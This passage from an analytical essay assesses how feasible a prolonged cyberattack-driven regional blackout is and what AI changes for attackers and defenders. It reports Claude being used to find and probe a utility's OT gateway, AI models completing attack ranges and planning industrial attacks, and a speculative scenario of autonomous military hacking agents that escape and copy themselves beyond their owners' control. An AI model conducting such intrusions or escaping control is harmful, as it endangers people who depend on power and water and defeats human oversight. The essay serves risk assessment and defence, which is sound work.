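That is why both blackouts were short for most people. According to Power Peak Digest, the transmission system was back at 12:22 a.m. the next day in Portugal and at 4:00 a.m. in Spain, less than 16 hours after the collapse. The 2003 blackout lasted two days in some parts of the United States, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week while the province was short of power.

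This protection is weaker against a deliberate attack than against an accident. Relays used to be electromechanical devices that hackers could not reach. *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018), a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, points out that nearly all relays are now small computers, and some accept remote commands. An attacker who could disable relays at many sites might turn a day-long blackout into one lasting months. The attackers near Kyiv apparently hoped to do this at one site in 2016.

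### How large a $100 billion blackout would be

According to a July 2026 GovAI report by Matthew van der Merwe, a cyberattack on the US grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. GovAI estimates that this would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

The December 2015 attack on Ukraine caused about 1.4 million person-hours without power, counting each of the 225,000 customers as one person. A week-long blackout (168 hours) affecting a hundred million people would cause 16.8 billion, about 12,000 times as many. If each Ukrainian customer was a household of 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 5,000.

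The reported US cyberattack on Venezuela's power in January 2026 may have been larger than the one on Ukraine. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* links it to the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, but the number of people who lost power to hacking that night is not public. Even if hacking had cut power to 3 million people for six hours, GovAI's scenario would be more than 900 times as large.

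The accidental blackouts come much closer to GovAI's scenario. In 2003, New York City took about 29 hours to restore all its power. If all 50 million people affected by that blackout had waited that long, the total would be 1.45 billion person-hours, about a twelfth of the scenario. This figure is rough because some places were without power for longer and many got it back sooner. In Spain and Portugal, about 55 million people lost power for at most 15.5 hours, which gives at most about 850 million person-hours, or about a twentieth.

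GovAI's scenario differs from the 2003 blackout mainly in duration. It affects twice as many people but lasts nearly six times as long. An attacker who repeated the 2003 blackout exactly would still have to keep the power off for most of another week.

### Two ways to make it last

GovAI considers two ways attackers could black out a large region for a week. In the first, they physically damage critical grid equipment, so power cannot return until someone repairs or replaces the equipment. In the second, they set off a cascading blackout and prolong it by interfering with the recovery.

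To damage equipment, attackers must first defeat its protection, and they must do so at many sites because the grid can work around the loss of a few. Starting a cascade could take fewer sites, but attackers would then have to stop a very large number of engineers, already aware of the problem, from restoring power. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers worked hard to slow repairs, but staff restored power within six hours. Attackers also tend to lose their access once the attack begins, since any utility's obvious response is to disconnect its control systems from everything else.

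In either approach, attackers are limited by operational capacity, because they would have to coordinate many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck, meaning no one missing secret or skill that would make the attack possible if attackers had it.

Attacking hundreds of targets is much harder than attacking one. The 2015 attackers needed months to prepare for three companies. An attack on 50 would need far more people who understand control systems, and every intrusion would have to stay secret until the last was ready. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered before the attack, the chance that all 50 stayed hidden would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. One discovery would not necessarily ruin the operation, but it could prompt defenders everywhere to search for the same intruders.

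Nobody has tried the kind of attack GovAI's finding concerns, so past attacks are consistent with the finding but cannot confirm it. In both Ukraine in October 2022 and Poland in December 2025, the attackers could do each of the necessary things somewhere but could not do all of them well in several places on the same day.

The strongest states are the most likely to have enough capacity for such an attack, but they have other reasons to hold back. GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation makes them considerably less willing to launch one outside a war. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, made a similar point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), saying that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. The experts Axios spoke to tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate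 attack. Deterrence of this kind provides little reassurance once a war has started.

### The Lloyd's scenario

The best-known description of such an attack is *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, a blackout across 15 US states and Washington DC, including New York City, leaves 93 million people without power and costs the US economy between $243 billion and just over $1 trillion.

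In the scenario, an unidentified group hires hackers who spend months planting malicious software in power plant control rooms. They get into more than 100 sites, but protective devices prevent the attack at 57 percent of them. On a summer day they damage 50 generators, which destabilizes the grid and causes cascading outages. Undamaged plants stay shut because their owners do not know what caused the damage. Half of the area has power again within three days, while parts of New York City wait up to two weeks.

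Lloyd's calls this an extreme event that is unlikely to happen, and says that it is not a prediction. The purpose was to make insurers think about which claims they might have to pay. Several assumptions make the result worse than it might be:

- The figure of 93 million is the whole population of two regions of the US grid, as Lloyd's' *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) explains. Everyone in both regions loses power at the start.
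- Losing a little over 18,000 megawatts, almost a tenth of the regions' peak demand, is enough to begin the blackout.
- Some companies notice odd traffic on their networks, but they do not tell one another about it.
- While the power is off, exports from the affected area stop completely, and consumption and labour productivity there fall by half.

The third assumption is important because the whole operation depends on nobody raising the alarm. It had some basis. CFR, the think tank that keeps the list of incidents Johansmeyer used, wrote that efforts to share warnings across the industry were at an early stage, and that security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable attacker.

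Lee and colleagues tried to estimate how improbable the scenario is. They rebuilt it from official data on 244 large power plants and simulated the attack 500,000 times for each set of assumptions. In each run, the attackers had some chance of compromising any given plant, and five in seven of the generators they reached were damaged. An attack succeeded if it knocked out 18,000 megawatts of generating capacity by damaging no more than 50 generators.

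With a 10 percent chance per plant, which the researchers thought closest to the Lloyd's description, even attackers who chose their targets well won only about 7 percent of the time. Their chance of winning was close to zero at 5 percent per plant, about 60 percent at 20 percent, and almost certain at 40 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, a modest gain in the attackers' skill takes them from probably losing to probably winning.

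This works for defenders as well. When Lee and colleagues made the 20 largest plants impossible to compromise, the success rate of attackers with a 20 percent chance per plant fell from 60 percent to 7 percent. Defences do not have to be perfect or equally good everywhere.

The simulation has serious limits, which its makers acknowledge. They had no data on how skilled real attackers are, so the answer can be anything from zero to 100 percent depending on the skill one assumes. They also ignored the risk of discovery, an omission that favours the attackers. Some details in the Lloyd's account contradict each other, so they had to choose an interpretation. I trust the shape of the result, with its sharp tipping point, much more than any of the percentages.

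Lloyd's placed the scenario within the once-in-200-years range that insurers must be able to withstand. If 7 percent of attempts succeed, one success every 200 years implies an attempt about every 14 years. There is no public record of such an attempt.

### Is $243 billion plausible?

Johansmeyer disputes the estimated cost. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and caused less than $10 billion in losses. Johansmeyer finds it hard to see how doubling the number of people affected could multiply the loss more than 24 times, even after allowing for inflation and a more connected economy.

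The objection leaves out duration. Lloyd's estimates that the region as a whole would lose the equivalent of 3.78 full days of power in the mildest version, 8.08 in a longer one and 13.83 in the most extreme. Converting these to hours and multiplying by 93 million people gives the person-hours in this table. For 2003, the table uses the $7 billion estimate that Lee and colleagues cite.

| Case | Person-hours | Direct loss | Direct loss per person-hour | Loss over five years |
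|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | 1.45 billion | $7 billion | About $5 | No estimate |
| GovAI's scenario | 16.8 billion | $100 billion | About $6 | No estimate |
| Lloyd's, mildest version | 8.4 billion | $61 billion | About $7 | $243 billion |
| Lloyd's, longer version | 18.0 billion | $130 billion | About $7 | $544 billion |
| Lloyd's, extreme version | 30.9 billion | $223 billion | About $7 | $1,024 billion |

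The mildest Lloyd's scenario is nearly six times as large as the 2003 blackout in person-hours. Multiplying the 2003 loss of $7 billion by six gives about $40 billion, or a little over $50 billion at 2015 prices, which is not far below the scenario's direct loss of $61 billion. The longer version is about the size of GovAI's scenario, with a similar direct loss.

The five-year loss, about four times the direct loss, looks high. It depends on a model of how the wider economy would react, and the estimates for 2003 did not measure the same thing. Johansmeyer is right that no blackout has caused losses close to Lloyd's headline totals. That is a reason to doubt those totals, but not the simpler claim that a week without power for 100 million people would cost something like $100 billion.

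These costs per person-hour are crude. Some losses, such as spoiled food, happen once, while others get worse the longer an outage lasts, so a 10-day blackout could cost more or less than ten times as much as a one-day blackout.

### Why a $10 billion attack looks much easier

GovAI judges a $10 billion attack on the grid to be qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion of damage comes to about 1.7 billion person-hours without power, only slightly more than in the 2003 blackout. Attackers who caused a cascade of that size would not have to keep the power off afterwards or destroy anything, which are the two hardest parts of the larger operation.

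Lee and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider damaging generators difficult and starting a cascade easier, because an intruder would only need to disconnect plants, not wreck them. They also expect a cascade to do much less harm, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for the Lloyd's scenario.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) models an even smaller case, in which a state attacks one large US utility. About a million customers lose power, and the losses run to billions of dollars. The attacker has to break into only one organisation, compared with dozens or hundreds of targets in GovAI's scenario.

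A $10 billion attack would still be one of the costliest cyberattacks ever. John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the costliest so far may have been NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage. Johansmeyer's records include a 2004 event that cost up to $40 billion, but both figures are well below $100 billion.

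AI companies often plan to add expensive safeguards to a model once it reaches a chosen level of dangerous ability. GovAI argues that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor basis for setting that level, partly because an AI system that let unskilled groups carry it out would probably already be more dangerous in other fields. The $10 billion attack may be a better basis, but it is less relevant to the question of collapse, because North America has already recovered from a blackout of about that size, in 2003.

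### Whether one shared weakness could do the work of hundreds of attacks

GovAI's limit and the simulation by Lee and colleagues both depend on attackers having to defeat many sites more or less separately. The best argument that a regional blackout could be easier is that many sites may share one weakness.

CFR cites a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of success at each one, independently of the others, the chance of succeeding at all nine would be 0.2 to the power of 9, or about one in 2 million. If all nine shared the same flaw, so that a method that worked on one worked on all, the chance would be 20 percent.

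Lee and colleagues assumed independence, but warned that if every control room in their region used the same equipment set up in the same way, a single successful method could raise the attackers' success rate to nearly 100 percent, however good the defences were against other methods. They concluded that variety in hardware, software and operating procedures is essential to defending a grid.

In some ways the grid is becoming less varied. Solar panels and batteries connect to it through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and a few manufacturers make a large share of these devices. Owners or suppliers often monitor thousands of inverters and batteries through one online service, so an attacker who controls an account on that service, or its software updates, may be able to reach every site at once. The attack on 30 Polish wind and solar farms worked for a similar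 reason, on a small scale.

Spain's blackout is an example on a much larger scale, though no attack caused it. Many wind and solar plants followed the same rule, which set the reactive power they absorbed according to their output, regardless of the voltage. Many also had protection settings that did not match regulations or the needs of the grid. When the voltage rose, generators in several provinces disconnected within about a second of one another. No one had to coordinate them, because they all responded to the voltage in the same way.

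The US government evidently takes the possibility seriously. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the high-voltage grid. The order targets foreign-made electrical equipment and software that could enable sabotage, according to Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*, a blog post from a security company. The order does not establish that anyone has hidden a means of sabotage in equipment already in use.

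Two days later the security firm Centrii published a model of coordinated attacks on grid batteries. Centrii estimated that an attack on 5.4 percent of Texas's grid batteries could leave 30 million people without power and cost between $12 billion and $65 billion, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). It put the probability of a major cyberattack on battery systems within five years at 92 percent, and warned that without more spending on security the danger could begin as early as 2027 or 2028.

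Centrii advises grid owners on this kind of risk, so it has a commercial interest in their being worried. That does not make the model wrong, but there is reason to doubt the 92 percent estimate. It is equivalent to about a 40 percent chance every year of a kind of attack that has no known precedent. Large grid batteries are new, so the absence of past attacks is less reassuring than it would be for older equipment, but it is still hard to see what evidence could support such a high and precise number.

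At $6 per person-hour, the cost range of $12 billion to $65 billion corresponds to 30 million people losing power for between nearly three days and about 15 days. The lower figure is plausible if the restart goes badly. The upper figure would require nearly all of Texas to stay without power for two weeks, and it is not obvious why misbehaving batteries would cause that once operators had disconnected them.

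Texas is also an unusually favourable case for an attacker. It has its own interconnection, much smaller than the Eastern one, so a disturbance of the same number of megawatts affects it more. But because its grid is separate, a cascade there would not readily spread to other states, and the 30 million people affected would be less than a third of the number in GovAI's scenario.

There is a strong case that shared weaknesses would make a blackout easier to start. Attackers would need far fewer separate break-ins and therefore fewer people, and GovAI thinks such people are scarce. The case that shared weaknesses would help keep the power off is weaker, because operators can isolate a misbehaving brand of equipment and restart without it if enough generation remains. To turn a day without power into a week, a shared flaw would have to let attackers damage equipment beyond quick repair, or affect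 so much of a region's supply that the region could not manage without it.

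## What AI changes for the attacker and the defender

If attackers mainly lack skilled people and the means to coordinate them, AI matters to a regional blackout to the extent that it can do those people's work. Most of the evidence comes from attackers caught using AI in 2026 and from tests of AI models on practice networks. Neither directly measures uplift, meaning how much AI improves an attacker's abilities. RAND, a US research organisation, has run a study of uplift in cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require AI developers to report how much uplift their models may give.

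### Attackers who used AI in 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered files from the attack and found that the attacker had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to help examine that break-in, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the findings from more than 350 recovered files, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

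The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information across it. The attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment, but Claude found a server that passed data between the office computers and the control systems, recognised what it was, and identified it as an important target. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

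AI mostly saved the attacker time. Claude found the gateway within hours of the break-in, while a person mapping the network by hand would usually need much longer. It also wrote a 17,000-line attack program and repaired it as parts failed. All of this used publicly known methods. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, though they make those systems easier for someone already in the office network to notice.

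So AI did help an attacker with no apparent knowledge of OT reach the login to an OT system. A password stopped the attack there, and nothing in the attacker's files suggests that they would have known what to do after getting in. This is only one case, and investigators know so much about it because they recovered those files. More careful attackers may be using AI in ways that nobody has discovered.

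The next warning came from the United States, where on 28 July 2026 Minnesota officials disclosed a cyberattack on more than 30 water systems but did not ask residents to change how they used water (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026). Two days later, the authorities were still looking for the source (WPLG, *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers*, 2026). Michigan then disclosed attacks on nine of its own systems, and an official said all nine were operating safely (Scripps News, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

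On 19 August, NSA (2026) and other US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against one common make of programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. The hackers had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and were also targeting other makes, according to *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary by WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information. Sabin (2026) reported in Axios's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that the common make had played a key role in the attacks on water systems.

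The evidence linking AI to the water attacks is limited. The agencies described the activity involving AI scripts as reconnaissance and capability development, which is preparation rather than sabotage. That activity and the attacks in Minnesota and Michigan involved the same type of device, but this does not establish that AI wrote the tools used in the attacks. Hackers also did not need AI for attacks of this kind. US agencies have tracked a group they believe is affiliated with Iran, which has attacked controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the group's method needs no software flaw and relies on the manufacturers' own legitimate software.

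The damage was small. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Experts told Sabin that AI had cut the time, cost and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses, but had not fundamentally changed how they break in. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to get hold of a device or study its manuals before attacking it.

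Anthropic's evidence points the same way. Its 13,873 observations of malicious activity all fell within the categories of a standard public catalogue of hacking techniques. The most dangerous attackers stood out because AI ran their operations from start to finish and chose each next step with no person involved. This matters because an attack on dozens of utilities requires a great deal of competent work done at the same time, but no exotic technique at any one of them.

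### What AI models can do on practice networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two "cyber ranges", practice networks that it builds for AI to attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's office network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site, and the attack has seven steps.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment like that in power stations.

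AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that about a month later, in May, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but even 7 percent would be worrying if an attacker could try many times.

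Both ranges are much easier to attack than a real utility. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, and nobody defends the network. The model is also not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a real intruder who does so may lose months of preparation. For these reasons, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It plans to add active defenders to later ranges.

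Two trends make it unwise to rely on any single result. One is that models get further when their users spend more on computing. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced the ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same number of completed attack steps, with no sign of a ceiling. To some extent, then, an attacker can make progress by paying for more computing instead of hiring people.

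The other trend is that models can complete longer tasks. AISI has a separate set of shorter hacking exercises, and it estimates how long each would take a human expert. In November 2025, it calculated that the length of exercise models could complete with an 80 percent success rate was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase every year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time, so these exercises can no longer measure how good it is. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, though, while the hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 spent months inside their victims' networks.

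Developers have released stronger models since May, so AISI's results are probably a floor for what the best AI can now do on these ranges. A newer test looked specifically at industrial attacks. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack, as Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported in October. The study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan:

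| Models tested | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | Roughly 90 percent |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 percent |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2 percent |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2 percent |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot cut off a user who misuses it. Given the gap between 90 and 36 percent, the models that plan best still seem to be mostly behind companies' safeguards. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and one of its founders thought better tools would have raised the scores.

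Frenos sells security, so alarming results are good for its business. The more important limit is that the models only had to write plans, and they received information about the target that a real attacker would have to steal. The study is good evidence that general knowledge of how to attack industrial systems is no longer scarce for people with access to the best models, but weak evidence about whether those people could cause a blackout.

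### From test scores to expected damage

Few researchers have tried to convert scores like these into damage. Barrett and colleagues, a team led by the research group SaferAI, did so for nine kinds of cyberattack, two of them on power utilities. For each, they calculated the expected loss per year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

Expected loss is the product of four factors, so modest increases in each can raise it a lot. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected loss would be about five times as large (1.5^4). The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack works only if every step does, from getting in to causing the damage. If an attack had eight steps that each worked 80 percent of the time, it would succeed in 17 percent of attempts. If AI raised each step to 90 percent, the attack would succeed in 43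 percent.

The researchers estimated the factors at three levels of AI: AI that gives attackers no useful help, the best AI of about October 2025, and AI that could solve the hardest tasks they used from two public hacking benchmarks. They gathered a range of estimates for each factor, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to see how the total varied.

Both utility scenarios involve a highly capable, state-level attacker. In the smaller one, tens of thousands of a regional utility's customers lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, the attack cuts off about a million customers. In both, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, and the strongest AI raised it further.

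The estimates assumed that the AI of late 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). In the larger scenario, AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks and probably could give that help. More groups would then attack large utilities, but successful attacks on them would increase less than those on small utilities. Models have improved quickly since then, so the third level may better describe the present.

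These estimates call for a lot of caution. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small companies. For the others, including both attacks on utilities, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the humans', but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimates of the overall increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

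That suggests the figures for utilities may be too low. But the model also leaves out any improvement in defences and assumes that attackers can use the AI without restrictions, which pushes the figures up. Barrett and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Even the larger scenario is small next to a regional blackout. If each of the million customers were a household of 2.5 people and the power stayed off for two days, the outage would total 120 million person-hours, about 1/140 of GovAI's $100 billion scenario. Both scenarios also concern a single utility, so they don't show whether AI would help an attacker hit dozens of utilities at once.

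### Whether AI can replace the people an attacker lacks

There is a decent case that AI can replace many of the human operators an attack needs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a large team, and AI models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests in 2026. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin that AI inside an industrial network could quietly map it without the time pressure that human hackers face. If one competent operator could supervise 50 intrusions, the shortage of people that GovAI describes would be much less of an obstacle.

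But GovAI's list of what attackers need also includes access, where AI helps less predictably. AI can find software flaws and try passwords faster than people can, but it cannot connect to a controller that has no route to the outside. Each extra site attacked also gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

Whether AI makes discovery more or less likely could be decisive. In the earlier example of 50 intrusions, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stay hidden was about 8 percent. Suppose the risk of discovery is proportional to the time an intruder spends preparing, and AI cuts that time to a quarter. The chance that all 50 stay hidden then rises to about 53 percent. If AI agents instead make so much noise that each intrusion's risk doubles to 10 percent, it falls to about 0.5 percent. AI agents face no penalty for noise in AISI's ranges, so those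 tests cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

Attackers also have to learn how each site works. Opening breakers is fairly simple once they have reached the controls, but damaging equipment requires knowing how a particular plant protects itself. State-aligned hackers seem to be gathering this knowledge. In 2025 several groups went beyond holding access and began collecting files that describe how industrial processes run and how operators have set them up, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which summarises a review by Dragos.

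Once someone has stolen such files, AI can read them much faster than a person can. Industrial companies also now put their OT problems to public AI models, and the security company Kaspersky expects attackers to eventually benefit from the expertise that accumulates there. That is possible, but it would more likely spread general know-how than the settings of one particular power station.

Attackers also need to test their attacks. The tool that might otherwise have damaged transmission equipment near Kyiv in 2016 failed because of errors in its code. AI is good at finding such errors, so future attackers will probably make fewer simple mistakes. But AI cannot easily let them rehearse on the real equipment, because rehearsing on a live grid would reveal the attack.

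Attackers may not need to be reliable, however, if they can try often enough. An AI that succeeded at only 30 percent of sites would need about 170 attempts to compromise 50. This works only if the 120 failures do not warn the other targets, which is unlikely because utilities share information about attacks. If the tipping point in reality is roughly as sharp as the one Lee and colleagues found in their simulation, AI could matter without transforming hacking, for example by doubling the attackers' success rate at each site.

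AI would help most where one technical skill holds attackers back. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, are the clearest example. Halstead and Righetti (2026) argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report, that the main obstacle to a destructive worm is an "elite exploit". Such a program takes over widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and needs no mistake by the user. The rest of the work is much easier.

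Something like a natural experiment began in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked elite exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms WannaCry, which did about $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which did about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion.

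Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months. Under that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative.

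An attacker has to overcome more than one obstacle to take down the grid, so an AI that supplied a missing exploit would still leave most of the work to be done. A worm could reach many utilities at once, which makes it the most plausible way for AI to exploit a weakness that many sites share. But a worm that wipes data mostly harms office computers. Some utilities might shut down equipment as a precaution, as companies sometimes do, and that could cause outages without any attack on the controls. To keep a region dark, the worm would have to work on control systems that differ from one company to the next, and staff could still disconnect those systems and run equipment by hand.

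AI therefore probably eases the limit on attackers' capacity considerably for starting a blackout, but much less for prolonging one. This fits GovAI's view that a grid attack causing $10 billion in damage is qualitatively easier than one causing $100 billion.

### Who would use it

GovAI has pointed out that an AI that let an unskilled group carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably already be more dangerous in other fields. Computer worms may be one example, since they require one rare skill rather than the many that a grid attack requires.

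That is a weak reason to worry less about the grid, though, because attackers do not always choose the most destructive option. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Sabin that infrastructure attracts state-backed hackers because even small disruptions are so visible. That visibility could also attract a group that wants attention.

The strongest states may already be able to carry out the $100 billion attack but be holding back for fear of retaliation, so GovAI considers it unclear what effect making the attack easier would have. AI might still encourage smaller attacks. In the larger utility scenario from Barrett and colleagues, the attacker wants to cause billions of dollars of losses without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain. AI that gave a state finer control over an attack could make this kind of attack more tempting.

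The 2026 war in Iran was a partial test of how well deterrence holds once fighting has started. After the war began, Iranian-based hackers attacked industrial controllers in several US sectors, which disrupted operations and caused financial losses, according to National Law Review's *Joint Advisory Warns of Iran Cyber Actors Attacking U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The United States is about as able to retaliate as any country could be, but this did not stop them.

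The attackers also did not black out a region. They may have lacked the ability, or they may have held back to avoid a much harsher response. Public evidence does not show which. If they lacked the ability, AI could supply some of it, and the most worrying attacker would be a medium-sized state at war, with some experience of industrial hacking and little left to lose. If they were holding back, better tools would change less.

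Some groups have no territory or government to retaliate against, and others may expect to go unidentified. That expectation has some basis, since investigators still disagree about who attacked Poland. There may also be groups that want a catastrophe and would accept any response to it. They are probably rare, and few would have the patience and skill for a grid attack today. AI uplift is most dangerous when it reaches these groups, because lack of ability is the main thing stopping them. Worms are a worrying precedent. Halstead and Righetti note that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, until better security made this much harder.

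An AI weapon that its owner had lost control of would also be impossible to deter. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have strong reasons to build fully autonomous hacking systems and aim them at electricity, fuel and water. A state could coerce its enemies by threatening services that civilians depend on. A smaller power might also want a "dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership or cut it off from the internet. Competition would then push states to deploy such systems before testing them properly. If one escaped and copied itself across many networks, its owner could not simply switch it off.

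Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks are an easier environment than a battlefield, because messages follow fixed formats, and that worms with no intelligence did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. The second is that a large AI model would be easy to spot as it copied itself. They point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that companies failed to notice in time. The third is that a treaty would help, which they doubt because hacking tools are cheap, easy to deny owning, and prone to leak.

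The reply about fragility is more convincing for offices than for power stations. A network message may have a clear format, but the effect of opening a particular breaker depends on the state of the surrounding grid. Dubber and Lazar themselves considered the final stage of an attack, in which the agent pursues its objective without guidance, the weakest part of such a system, and in 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. The Cooling Tower result suggests that this weakness is shrinking. Dubber and Lazar's scenario is speculative, but it is the one in which GovAI's point about retaliation is least reassuring.

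### What AI does for the defence

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and they have some advantages. They can examine their equipment openly, using its manuals and diagrams, while an intruder has to steal those documents and avoid detection. A model that can map a network continuously should also be able to read its logs all night, which matters to small utilities that cannot pay people to do so.

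Defenders must also fix the flaws they find. An office can usually install a software update within days, but at a utility, testing and upgrading a control system can interrupt a service that people need, and many operators are short of staff and money, as Sabin reports. Industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected messages, so even a failed attack might disrupt them. AI that finds flaws faster could therefore help attackers more than defenders in OT, at least until utilities can fix their systems at a similar pace.

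Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before its developer released it for anyone to download. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. It almost certainly would not be enough for control systems that utilities can update only during rare shutdowns. Respondents also expected safeguards on commercial models to hinder less skilled attackers most, because sophisticated ones could probably get round them.

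Much of what worked for attackers in 2026 did not depend on undiscovered flaws. Only a password protected the gateway in Monterrey, and Claude did not get past it. The attackers in Poland benefited from logins that required no second proof of identity. Utilities can fix weaknesses like these without waiting for a software update, and doing so would make AI less useful to an attacker. However, Dragos warns against relying on prevention alone and urges utilities to monitor their industrial networks closely enough to catch an intruder who gets in. Utilities have less time to do this if AI can find a route to the control systems within hours.

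Governments and companies began to respond in 2026. In July, a vice president of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that the Trump administration had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy sector. By October, according to Sabin, the White House, AI companies and security organisations had all started programmes to give infrastructure operators resources and lower their costs. One of these programmes was a foundation for US utilities set up by the consulting firm Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute.

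These programmes were only weeks old, and other efforts had gone backwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic security measures, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Security experts told Sabin that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources had left communities more exposed. CSIS found that the US government needed better coordination between agencies and clearer central leadership even for cyberattacks smaller than the one it imagines.

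## How long it takes to restore power

AI probably helps attackers more with starting a regional blackout than with prolonging one, and link 4 requires an outage of weeks or months. The likelihood of such a long outage depends mostly on whether the equipment survives, because engineers know how to restart an intact grid, although the process is slow and awkward.

### How a black start works

A large power station needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans and control computers have to run before the turbine can turn. It normally draws that power from the grid. When the whole grid is down, engineers carry out a black start, beginning with the few stations that can start without outside electricity. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because opening a gate takes little power. Some gas turbines can also do it, using a diesel generator or a battery.

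Using the terms in FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), the restart goes like this:

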